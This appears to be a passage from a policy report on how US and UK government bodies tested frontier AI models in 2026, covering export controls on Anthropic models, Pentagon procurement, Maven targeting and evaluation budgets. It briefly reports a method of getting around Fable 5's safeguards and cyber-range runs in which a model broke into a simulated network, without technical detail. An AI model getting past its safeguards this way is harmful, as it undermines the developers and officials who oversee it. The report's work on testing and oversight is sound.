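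Secrecy and the choice of tasks seem the most likely direct causes, and money seems to be one reason the British institute can do more kinds of work at once. The system cards cannot settle the question because they include only what developers chose to publish. Congress could learn more by asking CAISI for a confidential count of the flaws it has reported to American developers and how many they fixed.

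### Capability without a measure of reliability

The government tests that changed what was known about a model needed skilled staff, the right version of the model and a suitable test. If CAISI had used only GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%, it would have endorsed DeepSeek's claim. If OpenAI had not supplied Astra early and without its classifiers, UK AISI could not have reported what the model does without them. These cases show that governments can check some of what developers say. But the testers either used published weights or relied on the developer's consent, and they worked in fields where a computer can tell whether an attack or a program has succeeded.

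They also mostly measured the limits of what a model can do. On PortBench, CAISI reports the maximum share of hidden checks that a model's program passed. That is a sensible measure of ability, but a department that has to install the program would care more about the typical and worst attempts. Small samples are another obstacle. Twelve successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%, which would be unacceptable to a bank that wanted to rely on the same model.

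Officials still depend largely on developers for figures on performance in everyday use, and those figures can be wrong by accident. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published results on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the test. OpenAI found the error itself, nearly three weeks after the release. None of CAISI's published model evaluations covers medical advice.

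Britain has begun testing AI in ordinary use. UK AISI ran a pilot study with the government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI increases workers' productivity in common tasks. Its engineers also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. Both are more relevant to buyers than any cyber range test, though the first is only a pilot and the second covers a single organization's computers.

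The Zero Energy results show how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. The model found a way through a network where the designers had left none, so a water company might reasonably want to use it to look for holes in its own network. But a run counted as a success once the model obtained the password hash, and the company would also need to know how often the model crashed a server or locked out staff in the process.

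## How officials bought, deployed and restricted models in 2026

In 2026, American officials had to decide how to respond to an Anthropic model that could attack computer networks, whether to take two others off the market, and how far to rely on AI in choosing targets for air strikes. Government testers had examined some of these models, but there is little public sign that officials made any of these decisions because of the test results.

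### The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it out of general release because of its cyber abilities. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that the company instead offered it to a small group of firms through a program called Project Glasswing.

The government was poorly prepared, despite more than a year of warnings that models were approaching this level. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes how the White House hurriedly set up a multi-agency task force, while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who described days of round-the-clock alarm.

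Officials could use at least one independent measurement, UK AISI's April test on an undefended simulated network. The model's successes there were enough to justify warning the banks, but they could not show whether a bank's security team would stop an attack.

CAISI was poorly placed to add to this because it had a new head just as officials needed advice about an Anthropic model. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the White House had forced out the previous director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic.

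CISA, which helps defend the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. It received full access around June 10, roughly two months after the announcement, as DiMolfetta reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). Some private companies had been able to use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems well before then.

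The Institute for Progress uses the episode to argue for a larger CAISI budget. More staff might have helped the government to anticipate the model, but CISA's problem seems to have been partly political, and a larger CAISI budget could not have settled whether agencies were allowed to use the model. The White House had tried to ban Anthropic's products, and a judge had blocked the wider ban. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agencies were eager for the new model but that the White House gave them no guidance on using it.

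### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted that the company gave only to selected users. Both were offline by Friday, June 12.

The cause was a reported way around Fable's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about on Thursday after they had asked the company for feedback on the model. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, summarizing Politico's reporting, describes a meeting that included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, followed by three calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A senior official said the White House had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate, but a person familiar with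 the company's position said officials had simply set a 90-minute deadline and given no details of the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

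The officials did have evidence from outside the developer. It came from Amazon, which had a financial reason not to exaggerate the danger because it is a major investor in Anthropic. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had reviewed Amazon's findings with the NSA, which thought they showed a serious vulnerability. It is unclear whether the NSA also repeated the attack, which would have been a stronger check than reviewing the findings.

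Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was, saying that the method was narrow, that it revealed only minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do much the same. A few days later, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) noted that almost everything known about the episode was secondhand and that the order was not public. At least one security researcher who had seen the underlying work called it defensive research, not a jailbreak. A single source said officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

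Testers could have settled much of the technical dispute by trying the method on a wide range of cyber tasks to see how many it unlocked, then giving the same tasks to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had done equally well, removing Fable would have done little to stop attackers. But UK AISI needs one to two weeks for even a quick automated round of testing, and the officials acted in about a day.

The order's legal basis did not require officials to make such a comparison or to measure what a model does. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* lists two grounds. The first lets officials impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second applies when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China.

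Suspending a model before testing it can still be reasonable. If the model lets strangers carry out serious attacks, leaving it available during testing gives them more time to use it, and officials can lift the suspension once tests show the danger is small. This argument holds only if someone runs the tests during the suspension and officials consider the results. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but in a statement quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* it asked for a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

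### CAISI's part in the decisions

CAISI's parent department issued the order, and the center seems to have tested the model only days before. The newsletter Transformer reports that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, briefed officials or received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities, but that the center's evaluations had little influence. Transformer says the outcome depended on a contest among people with access to the president, including Bessent, Wiles, David Sacks and several business leaders.

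Other reporting fits this account but does not independently confirm it. Politico, as relayed by the Hindustan Times, reported that Amazon supplied the evidence and the NSA reviewed it, and described no role for CAISI. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that CAISI's public assessments had been halted. Together, these reports make it plausible that the center had little influence on the decision, but neither rules out that its results reached the NSA or the White House privately.

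CAISI became more visible once the models were offline. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company on restoring access. In a June 26 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5, so Anthropic could supply that model to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Officials may have had new test results by then, but the public record shows only negotiations.

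The evidence about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is thinner. Transformer reports that the administration delayed the model and then approved it, again with CAISI only marginally involved in the decision. Mondaq describes an unnamed developer that showed its new models to the government and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of trusted partners on June 26. The developer called this a "short-term step" while the administration worked out the process in the June executive order. The description fits OpenAI and supports the report of a delay at the government's request, but Transformer is the only source for CAISI's lack of influence over GPT-5.6.

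CAISI had tested at least one of the models in these cases, but no rule required the decision-makers to ask for its findings, wait for them or explain why they had set them aside. The lack of such a rule was a more immediate obstacle than the center's budget.

### What agencies ask of vendors

Most government decisions about AI are ordinary purchases, and officials have more time to make them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit published in April, examined 13 purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration. It drew on 44 contracts and agreements dating from 2018 to early 2025 and on interviews with officials, including some at the Commerce Department.

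Some agencies began with a need and looked for a product to meet it. In other cases, the vendor introduced a capability the agency had not asked for. For example, the General Services Administration bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot. GAO does not estimate how common this is, and the audit's 13 cases can't be used to estimate it because they were not a random sample.

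A feature the agency didn't request is hard to test because nobody has written down what it must do. Accepting such features can give the agency new capabilities as soon as the vendor offers them. But GAO warns that without AI terms in the contract, agencies face a greater risk of unexpected costs and of models that become less reliable over time.

Officials at all five agencies said they had trouble choosing testing methods, both before and after awarding a contract. A Veterans Affairs team buying software to help assess benefit claims lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a tool for drafting disaster plans through an existing contract to save time, but could not require the supplier to test it after the award.

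The audit also found that FEMA staff had noticed that a model for assessing storm damage from aerial images struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling. They told the vendor but did not document the problem, and the agency renewed the contract for another year. FEMA has since retired both tools. None of the four agencies systematically recorded lessons from its purchases, and all four agreed to start doing so.

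Other purchases went better. The General Services Administration runs the same tests on leading models over time to see whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. Veterans Affairs retired a tool that searched survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts because it did not improve on existing methods enough to justify the cost. The White House budget office advises agencies to test products before buying them, using data the vendor cannot see. An agency with competent staff can do this without new legal powers, because a vendor that wants the contract has a reason to cooperate.

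### The Pentagon's 30-day rule

On January 9, the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy in which Hegseth set out a much faster approach. He told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and said this would be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models.

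The rule is therefore mainly a condition for choosing suppliers and does not require every unit to adopt each model within a month. It still leaves testers little time, because the 30 days start at public release. Unless the vendor has given the Pentagon earlier access, the developer's system card may be the most detailed evidence available at that point.

The strategy has no matching requirement for accuracy. Hegseth asked for measures of how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and said decisions about future funding would depend mainly on use and mission effects. The only benchmarks he ordered were for "model objectivity", in a passage on keeping ideology out of the models.

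He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers the department must eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute, which probably includes most tests of a commercial model. There is no public record of how often it has waived such tests.

The strategy assigned the board to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also supervises the Chief Digital and AI Office and its Responsible AI Division. This recreates for AI part of the conflict of interest that Congress removed from weapons testing in 1983.

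In practice the department moved more slowly than the strategy demanded. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its three million staff access to commercial models. The platform started with Google's Gemini, and others were promised soon. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the two models arrived on August 31, 2026. Both had clearance to handle sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns the security of the computer system a model runs on, not whether the model's answers are right.

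### The June memorandum

In June, President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay". The published text contains no one-month deadline, although War on the Rocks, a defense commentary site, attributes one to it. The 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's strategy.

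The memorandum is more favorable to testing than the strategy is. One of its four principles is "assurance", which includes testing AI systems and ensuring they are reliable and controllable. Trump gave the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the NSA's director, 120 days to submit standard test methods to the White House. Another provision calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", but it sets no acceptable failure rate and names no office to decide whether a particular system is good enough.

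If War on the Rocks is right that Trump signed it on June 5, the test methods were due on October 3. The agencies can classify them. Neither the Commerce Department nor NIST appears in the text, so CAISI has no assigned role in writing the methods.

One clause requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers considerably, because a developer could no longer make a test result obsolete with an unannounced update. The clause also bars companies from keeping the ability to switch such a system off, a possibility the Pentagon had come to fear during its dispute with Anthropic.

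### The Anthropic dispute and the new vendors

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and argued that a private company should not decide how the government responds in an emergency. By March 2026 the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it usually reserves for contractors tied to foreign adversaries, and ordered staff to remove the company's products. In August a federal judge ruled that the designation and related actions were "illegal and baseless".

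The public dispute was over what Claude should be allowed to do and had little to do with how well it did it. But the two questions are connected, because a company that doubts its model is reliable enough to fire weapons without supervision has a technical reason to forbid that use. An independent test could have shown whether the doubt was justified, but War on the Rocks argues that the department lacked the means to run one. The June memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to waivers.

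On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors authorized for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This made it less dependent on a single company and gave it more models to compare, but it also created more work for testers. If each vendor released one new model every three months, the department would have 32 a year to examine, or about one every 11 days. War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon did not expand its testing staff and equipment to match.

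### Claude and Maven in Operation Epic Fury

The most consequential use of a frontier model in 2026 was probably in Operation Epic Fury, an American military campaign of 38 days and 13,000 strikes. According to War on the Rocks, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir, to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Project Maven, the program behind the platform, has since claimed a pace of 5,000 targets in one day.

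No one has published an independent measurement of how often those recommendations were wrong. The nearest public figures date from 2024, when Maven correctly identified 60% of objects in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, compared with 84% for human analysts. In August 2026, War on the Rocks still described these as the most recent public test data. The gap between Maven and the analysts may have closed, grown or reversed since 2024.

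The old figures are also for a different task, recognizing objects in images, whereas Claude reportedly helped generate and rank targets. They don't establish that 400 of the 1,000 targets were mistakes, because analysts may have corrected many errors and the software has had two years to improve. But even a correct list of objects can lead to a bad ranking, for example if a model fails to account for a building now being used as a shelter. Officials would need to test the recognition software, the language model and the people who use both separately.

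Intelligence officials aim to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour with Maven. If 20 officers shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That might be enough to confirm a tank in an empty field, but probably not to check who lives in an apartment block.

GAO's April audit helps explain the missing evidence. Officials told the auditors that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements in order to get new capabilities quickly, then found it could not hold vendors to account. Their later contracts contain more specific requirements, and they are adding measures of model performance. They have also given several vendors small contracts to test their products before making larger commitments. The program may well have the results, but outsiders cannot see them.

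### The case for speed

Hegseth's main argument is that delay leads to deaths and lost battles, because troops who wait for a better tool must fight without it while a faster-moving enemy gains an advantage. He wrote in his strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials elsewhere in the government could cite CISA as another example of harmful delay, since it went about two months without a model that might have helped it find weaknesses in important networks.

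The Pentagon also argues that people learn more from using a system than from testing it in advance. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", in which operators report problems within days so that developers can fix them. FEMA's experience gives this some support. Its staff learned by using the damage model that it confused different kinds of dwelling, an error that a laboratory test might have missed if it included only one kind of house.

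The most distinctive argument for removing barriers is that models change faster than the usual test cycle. War on the Rocks, which is critical of the Pentagon's approach, agrees that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago. Certifying a system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and its developer may replace the model several times in that period.

The case for testing each version at length weakens as models are replaced more quickly. Suppose a new model will serve for 90 days before it is replaced, and testing would take 30 of those days but halve the harm from its faults. If B is the benefit of a day's use and H is the daily harm without testing, deploying the model at once yields 90B − 90H, while testing it first yields 60B − 30H. Testing is the better choice only if H is more than half of B. For a weapon that serves for three years, the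 same month of testing is worthwhile once H exceeds about 5% of B.

### The reply

The calculation assumes that troops have nothing to use while they wait. If they already have the previous model, B is only the advantage of the new one over the old, which may be small. Troops then lose less from a month's delay, but the harm from new, unknown faults stays the same. The argument for speed is strongest for a first system that meets an urgent need and weaker for a routine upgrade.

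As far as the record shows, other obstacles also slowed the Pentagon more than tests did. War on the Rocks blames security authorizations, slow clearances, too few engineers, restricted access to data and a shortage of computing power, along with weak evaluation. A new engineer may wait most of a year for a clearance. The Barrier Removal Board cannot supply trained staff by waiving tests, so skipping them may save much less time than Hegseth's strategy suggests.

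The critics add that good testing can speed up adoption. Officers who discover a model's faults by accident may stop trusting it and return to their old methods, while others may trust it too much because it writes fluently and gives precise coordinates. If testers can tell officers where the model fails, they can use it more confidently elsewhere. This is plausible, but the commentary includes no measurements of how testing affected adoption of any particular military system.

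### Whether monitoring can replace testing

For some uses, monitoring after deployment is good enough. The Pentagon wants staff to use ChatGPT for documents, logistics and administration. If the model fills in a travel form incorrectly, someone will usually notice and return it. Fixing the mistake takes a few minutes, and the model's developers can learn from it. A month of testing before deployment would be hard to justify for such work.

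Targeting is different because the errors are hard to see and impossible to undo. If reviewers recognize one in five serious errors, the first one they recognize will be, on average, the fifth to occur. Reports from a battlefield also take time. If a system produced 1,000 targets a day, with serious errors in 1% of them, ten more errors would accumulate each day that officers waited for reliable reports.

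Monitoring also requires a baseline. An official who knows that a model was right 90% of the time before deployment can investigate if its accuracy falls to 80%. Without the earlier figure, she may mistake poor performance for normal performance. The 2024 test of Maven provides such a baseline, and a similar evaluation now would show whether the software has caught up with human analysts.

Monitoring also requires someone with the right and the time to do it. FEMA could not require its supplier to run tests after the award because the contract did not provide for them. The Pentagon's usage figures would not substitute for monitoring, because they would rise if officers approved recommendations out of habit. Monitoring also cannot reveal how an adversary will attack a system if the adversary is saving that attack for the start of a war.

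A department could combine the two by requiring more evidence for uses where an error could do more harm. It might use a new model for paperwork soon after release while testing a copy on live targeting data, with the copy's recommendations hidden from the officers in charge. Testers could compare the copy's answers with those of the approved model and with what analysts later established. Troops would keep using their existing system during the test, so nobody would act on the copy's mistakes.

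Much of the conflict between speed and testing arises because officials write the tests too late. If they start only when a model is released, they can easily spend 30 days deciding what to measure. If they already had a set of secret mission tasks, which Mystic Depot is meant to produce, they could spend that time running tests and reading the logs. UK AISI's quick automated round would fit within the 30 days, but gathering evidence of a very low failure rate would still take longer.

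## What adequate testing would cost

Officials who want tests ready before a model arrives have to pay engineers and specialists all year, even in months with no important releases. In a detailed estimate, IFP, the think tank that used the Mythos episode to argue for a larger CAISI, put the cost of a limited center at $26 million a year and a fully equipped one at $84 million. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026. But leading tests have become obsolete faster than IFP assumed, and the estimate leaves out military operational testing.

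### How $52 million becomes $84 million

IFP began with the duties in President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan and in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement of the renamed center. It talked to people at leading evaluation organizations, estimated how many staff each duty would need, and grouped the duties into four workstreams. The staff numbers below are each sum divided by IFP's cost per person, rounded to the nearest ten.

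| Workstream | Cost a year | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 40 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 30 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **150** |

IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year. It multiplied $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs. It used the same rate for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

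IFP allows one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, then adds 10% for other overheads. It adds a further 10% of that sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. With one support worker for every six technical staff, $52 million rises to $60.7 million, then to $66.7 million with overheads and $78.7 million with contracts, grants and computing. With one for every ten, the total is $74.2 million.

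These percentages therefore account for $74 million to $79 million of IFP's "up to" $84 million. IFP's full calculation is in a spreadsheet, and the difference may come from extra leadership or briefing posts. To reach $84 million with the published percentages, CAISI would need about one support worker for every four technical staff. IFP may also count some costs twice, because the 1.8 multiplier already covers many of NIST's running costs before the extra 10% is added. Neither problem changes the conclusion that CAISI has far too little money for the duties on the list.

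The center may not need all $84 million to check capability claims. Only the two middle workstreams, which total $38.3 million before the additions, involve building or running tests, and part of that money pays for standards and research on foreign AI. A limited version of the center would still run core tests on new models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, cyber capabilities, and hidden backdoors, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or foreign partners. The administration's $27 million request for 2027 (an $11 million base plus a $16 million expansion) would pay for roughly this version. Officials prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

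IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. This is a weak guide to how much it needs to spend, because a test costs about the same in either country. A simulated company network, for example, takes the same amount of engineering time to build in both. The figure also looks high. The Associated Press comparison implies that UK AISI spends about $80 million a year, and federal spending is roughly four times British public spending, so the same share would be about $320 million. IFP may have used a larger British figure or a narrower definition of the budget.

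### How long tests last and what they cost to run

IFP expects that once CAISI has built its tests, they "can run for many years before needing major updates", so the builders could move to other work, such as running the tests. But FrontierMath's hardest tier went from almost unsolved to saturated in 14 months, and the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23% to 80% in eight months.

Suppose the $24.6 million team can build a complete set of tests in a year. If the set lasts five years, replacing it costs $4.9 million a year, and most of the team is free for other work. If it lasts 14 months, the cost is $21.1 million a year, and almost nobody is free. If it lasts eight months, CAISI needs a team 50% larger. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, since part of the workstream goes to standards for things like secure data centers, which should last longer than test questions.

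Later sets may also cost more than the first. Esposito and Zhang assumed this in their model and did not measure it, but their pay data give it some support. Professionals doing the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium 28 percentage points higher than those doing the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

IFP's 8% for computing comes to about $5.7 million a year. Whether that is enough depends almost entirely on which tests CAISI runs. One model's attempts at the 68 problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set reportedly cost more than $220,000, or over $3,200 per problem. UK AISI's hardest cyber range cost far less to run.

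| Test | Cost for one model | What $5.7 million would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy cyber range | $168 for a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra | 34,000 runs |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | About $26,000 for GPT-6 Astra's best result | 220 results |
| FrontierMath Erdős problems | Over $220,000 | 25 sets of attempts |

If the Pentagon's eight vendors released 32 models a year, testing them all on one set of problems as expensive as the Erdős problems would cost CAISI $7 million, more than the computing budget. Testing them on three such sets, perhaps for cyber work, biology and software, would cost $21.1 million.

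Only the first row of the next table, $84 million, is IFP's own total. The other rows show that total recalculated with tests that last eight months, with the three expensive sets, and with both.

| Assumption | Staff and overheads | Contracts | Computing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's equipped center | $71 million | $7 million | $6 million | $84 million |
| Dearer runs | $71 million | $7 million | $21 million | $99 million |
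| Tests last eight months | $88 million | $9 million | $6 million | $103 million |
| Both | $88 million | $9 million | $21 million | $118 million |

If tests lasted only six months, the last total would rise to about $136 million. The $100 million a year that Vedomosti found in the House Republicans' bill would roughly cover either problem alone.

CAISI could avoid much of the extra computing cost by screening models first. If it ran cheap tests on all 32 models and gave the three expensive sets only to the eight that looked meaningfully stronger, the expensive runs would cost $5.3 million, close to what IFP allowed. CAISI could also share the cost of new tests with UK AISI. Prices also fall. The median run on Zero Energy cost two and a half times as much with GPT-6 Astra as with its successor.

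Screening helps less when officials want evidence of reliability. Ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $504,000 at $168 each. Repeating the trials every month for one frequently updated model would cost $6 million a year, more than IFP's whole computing budget. IFP's figure is reasonable for testing what models can do but much too low for measuring how often they fail.

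A follow-up from the Institute for Progress in August 2026 repeats the figure of "at least $84 million" but proposes more work for CAISI. The center would write guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability and help lead a consortium with industry that would coordinate testbeds for AI hardware. Some of that money might come from companies or philanthropists, but the center's staff would still need time for the work.

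### Military and infrastructure costs

Neither IFP nor War on the Rocks puts a price on operational testing of military AI. The main items are clear enough:

- **Cleared staff.** An engineer who costs $350,000 a year and waits nine months for a clearance has cost about $260,000 before starting classified work, unless the employer has something else for them to do.
- **Classified computing.** Pentagon-owned facilities need six to 18 months for accreditation, and classified or complex ones can need more than two years.
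- **Expert-written tasks.** Specialists have to write and check each scenario.
- **Human-machine trials.** Officers have to leave their normal duties to take part, and testers need a comparison group that works without the model.
- **Retesting.** Each update to the model can bring back much of the cost of the original trials.

In a hypothetical case, the Army wants to test whether an agent gives safe advice on moving supplies, and to rule out a serious failure rate above 1%. That takes about 300 different scenarios without a serious failure. If two experts spend a week writing and checking each scenario, at about $7,000 a week per person, the scenarios cost $4.2 million. Each trial occupies ten officers for half a day. At $1,500 per person per day, the trials cost $2.25 million with the agent and the same again for the comparison group, so the first test costs about $8.7 million.

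After an update, the Army could reuse the comparison group's results and retest for only $2.25 million, though it would need officers who had not seen the scenarios. But if it tested all 32 releases from the eight vendors, testing for this one mission would cost $72 million a year, nearly as much as IFP's whole equipped center. With only two vendors, it would cost $18 million a year, but the Army would be more exposed to a fault in either one.

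Even the higher sum is small by the Pentagon's standards. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the department's budget request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. That is only a request, and like the British comparison, it shows what the government could afford but not what it needs. Testing might also recover some of its cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that without standard benchmarks, the Pentagon risks buying models that underperform and then paying to revise the contracts.

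Evidence on power and water is thinner. In December 2025 NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, established two centers with $20 million in initial funding, according to Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. One works on AI in manufacturing, including how to check that an automated inspection system catches more defects. The money is for starting two research programs, so it is a poor guide to what a realistic testbed for a water plant would cost. That would depend mostly on whether utilities already had good simulators and would share their records of past failures.

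### Who should pay and who should choose the testers

Congress could give all this money to CAISI or use outside testers. The proposals differ most in who pays and who chooses the tester.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger CAISI | Taxpayers | The government tests models itself | Federal pay limits and political control |
| Federally funded research centers | Taxpayers | The sponsoring agency | Slow to set up; dependent on the sponsor |
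| Clearinghouse | Developers who opt in | A neutral federal body | Developers can stay out |
| Direct fees | Each developer | The developer | Testers fear losing the customer |

Enlarging CAISI would be the quickest option, because it already has agreements with developers and people who know how to test their models. IFP points out that the administration could find much of the money without waiting for Congress. NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of the agency's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. Raising CAISI's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take about a tenth of the money they can move, so the stalled appropriation is not the only reason CAISI has so little. But the money would come from other NIST laboratories, which already face a possible cut from the House.

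Pay would remain a problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* estimates that AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the usual federal pay cap, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center, a private organization that works for an agency under a long-term contract and can pay more than the civil service. A small version with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it cites Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million.

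That is about $186,000 per employee, roughly half of IFP's rate. A new center that recruited mainly AI researchers would probably cost more per employee than the institute does, so $130 million might pay for far fewer than 700 people.

Another paper from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that existing centers, including the Software Engineering Institute and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the cyber tests under the June 2026 order. Security agencies would still make the final decision. The centers' agreements restrict outside work, so the centers do not depend on money from the developers they would assess. The paper calls the added cost manageable because the centers already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. This is plausible for cyber work, but according to the proposal for a new laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defense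 and does not evaluate frontier models comprehensively.

Relying on an outside center also has risks, as the Pentagon's operational test office found when a halted contract disrupted its access to test data. Agencies have renewed contracts with such centers without seriously considering alternatives, and some centers have gradually taken on work outside their original missions.

A commercial contractor could start sooner. Scale AI's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes that the government choose the risks, outside firms build and run the tests, and agencies interpret the results, all without a new law. Scale would expect to win some of that work. Under its earlier arrangement with CAISI, developers could decide whether to share their results with the center, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. If a government pays for a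 test, it should make sure it receives the result.

Developers could pay instead. If the five companies with CAISI agreements split $84 million a year equally, each would pay about $17 million, while training a single large model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. But a company that hires its own evaluator can also drop it. AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused the top rating, a bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Government certification of the agencies did not protect people who trusted the ratings.

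In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law on standards for independent verification organizations and another creating a registry of AI evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that developers keep paying for evaluations but no longer choose their evaluators. Participating companies would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would accredit auditors and assign one to each audit. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing work over a harsh report. A related proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, calls for a shared fund with rules on which assessors qualify and which methods they may use.

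Because the clearinghouse's fees are voluntary, a developer that expected a bad report could stay out, and the budget would shrink just when it was most needed. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for any company that sells a frontier model to the government. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so it could come under the same political pressure as CAISI. Part of the case for it is that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but a president who could influence CAISI might also influence the officials who assign its auditors.

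Fees do not buy access either. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in October. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, auditors learn less if a company's staff are afraid to talk to them.

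A mixed system would avoid the worst of these weaknesses. CAISI needs public money for its own staff and secret tests so it can check anyone's results. Existing research centers could handle classified work while CAISI grows, and a clearinghouse with compulsory fees could pay for routine audits before release. The government should not let developers pay for tests that determine whether it restricts their products, unless someone else chooses the tester.

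### Which tests before which deployments

Officials could save money by matching the amount of testing to the harm a mistake would do. The White House's criteria are still secret, so the table shows one possible sequence. Each row adds to the tests in the rows before it, and the costs cover only computing, at $168 a trial.

| Deployment | Tests to add | Clean trials | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
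| Drafting and paperwork | Secret samples of the agency's own work; basic attempts to hijack the model | 30 | $5,000 |
| Agent with access to internal systems | Attacks by a skilled team; checks that software limits on the agent hold | 300 | $50,000 |
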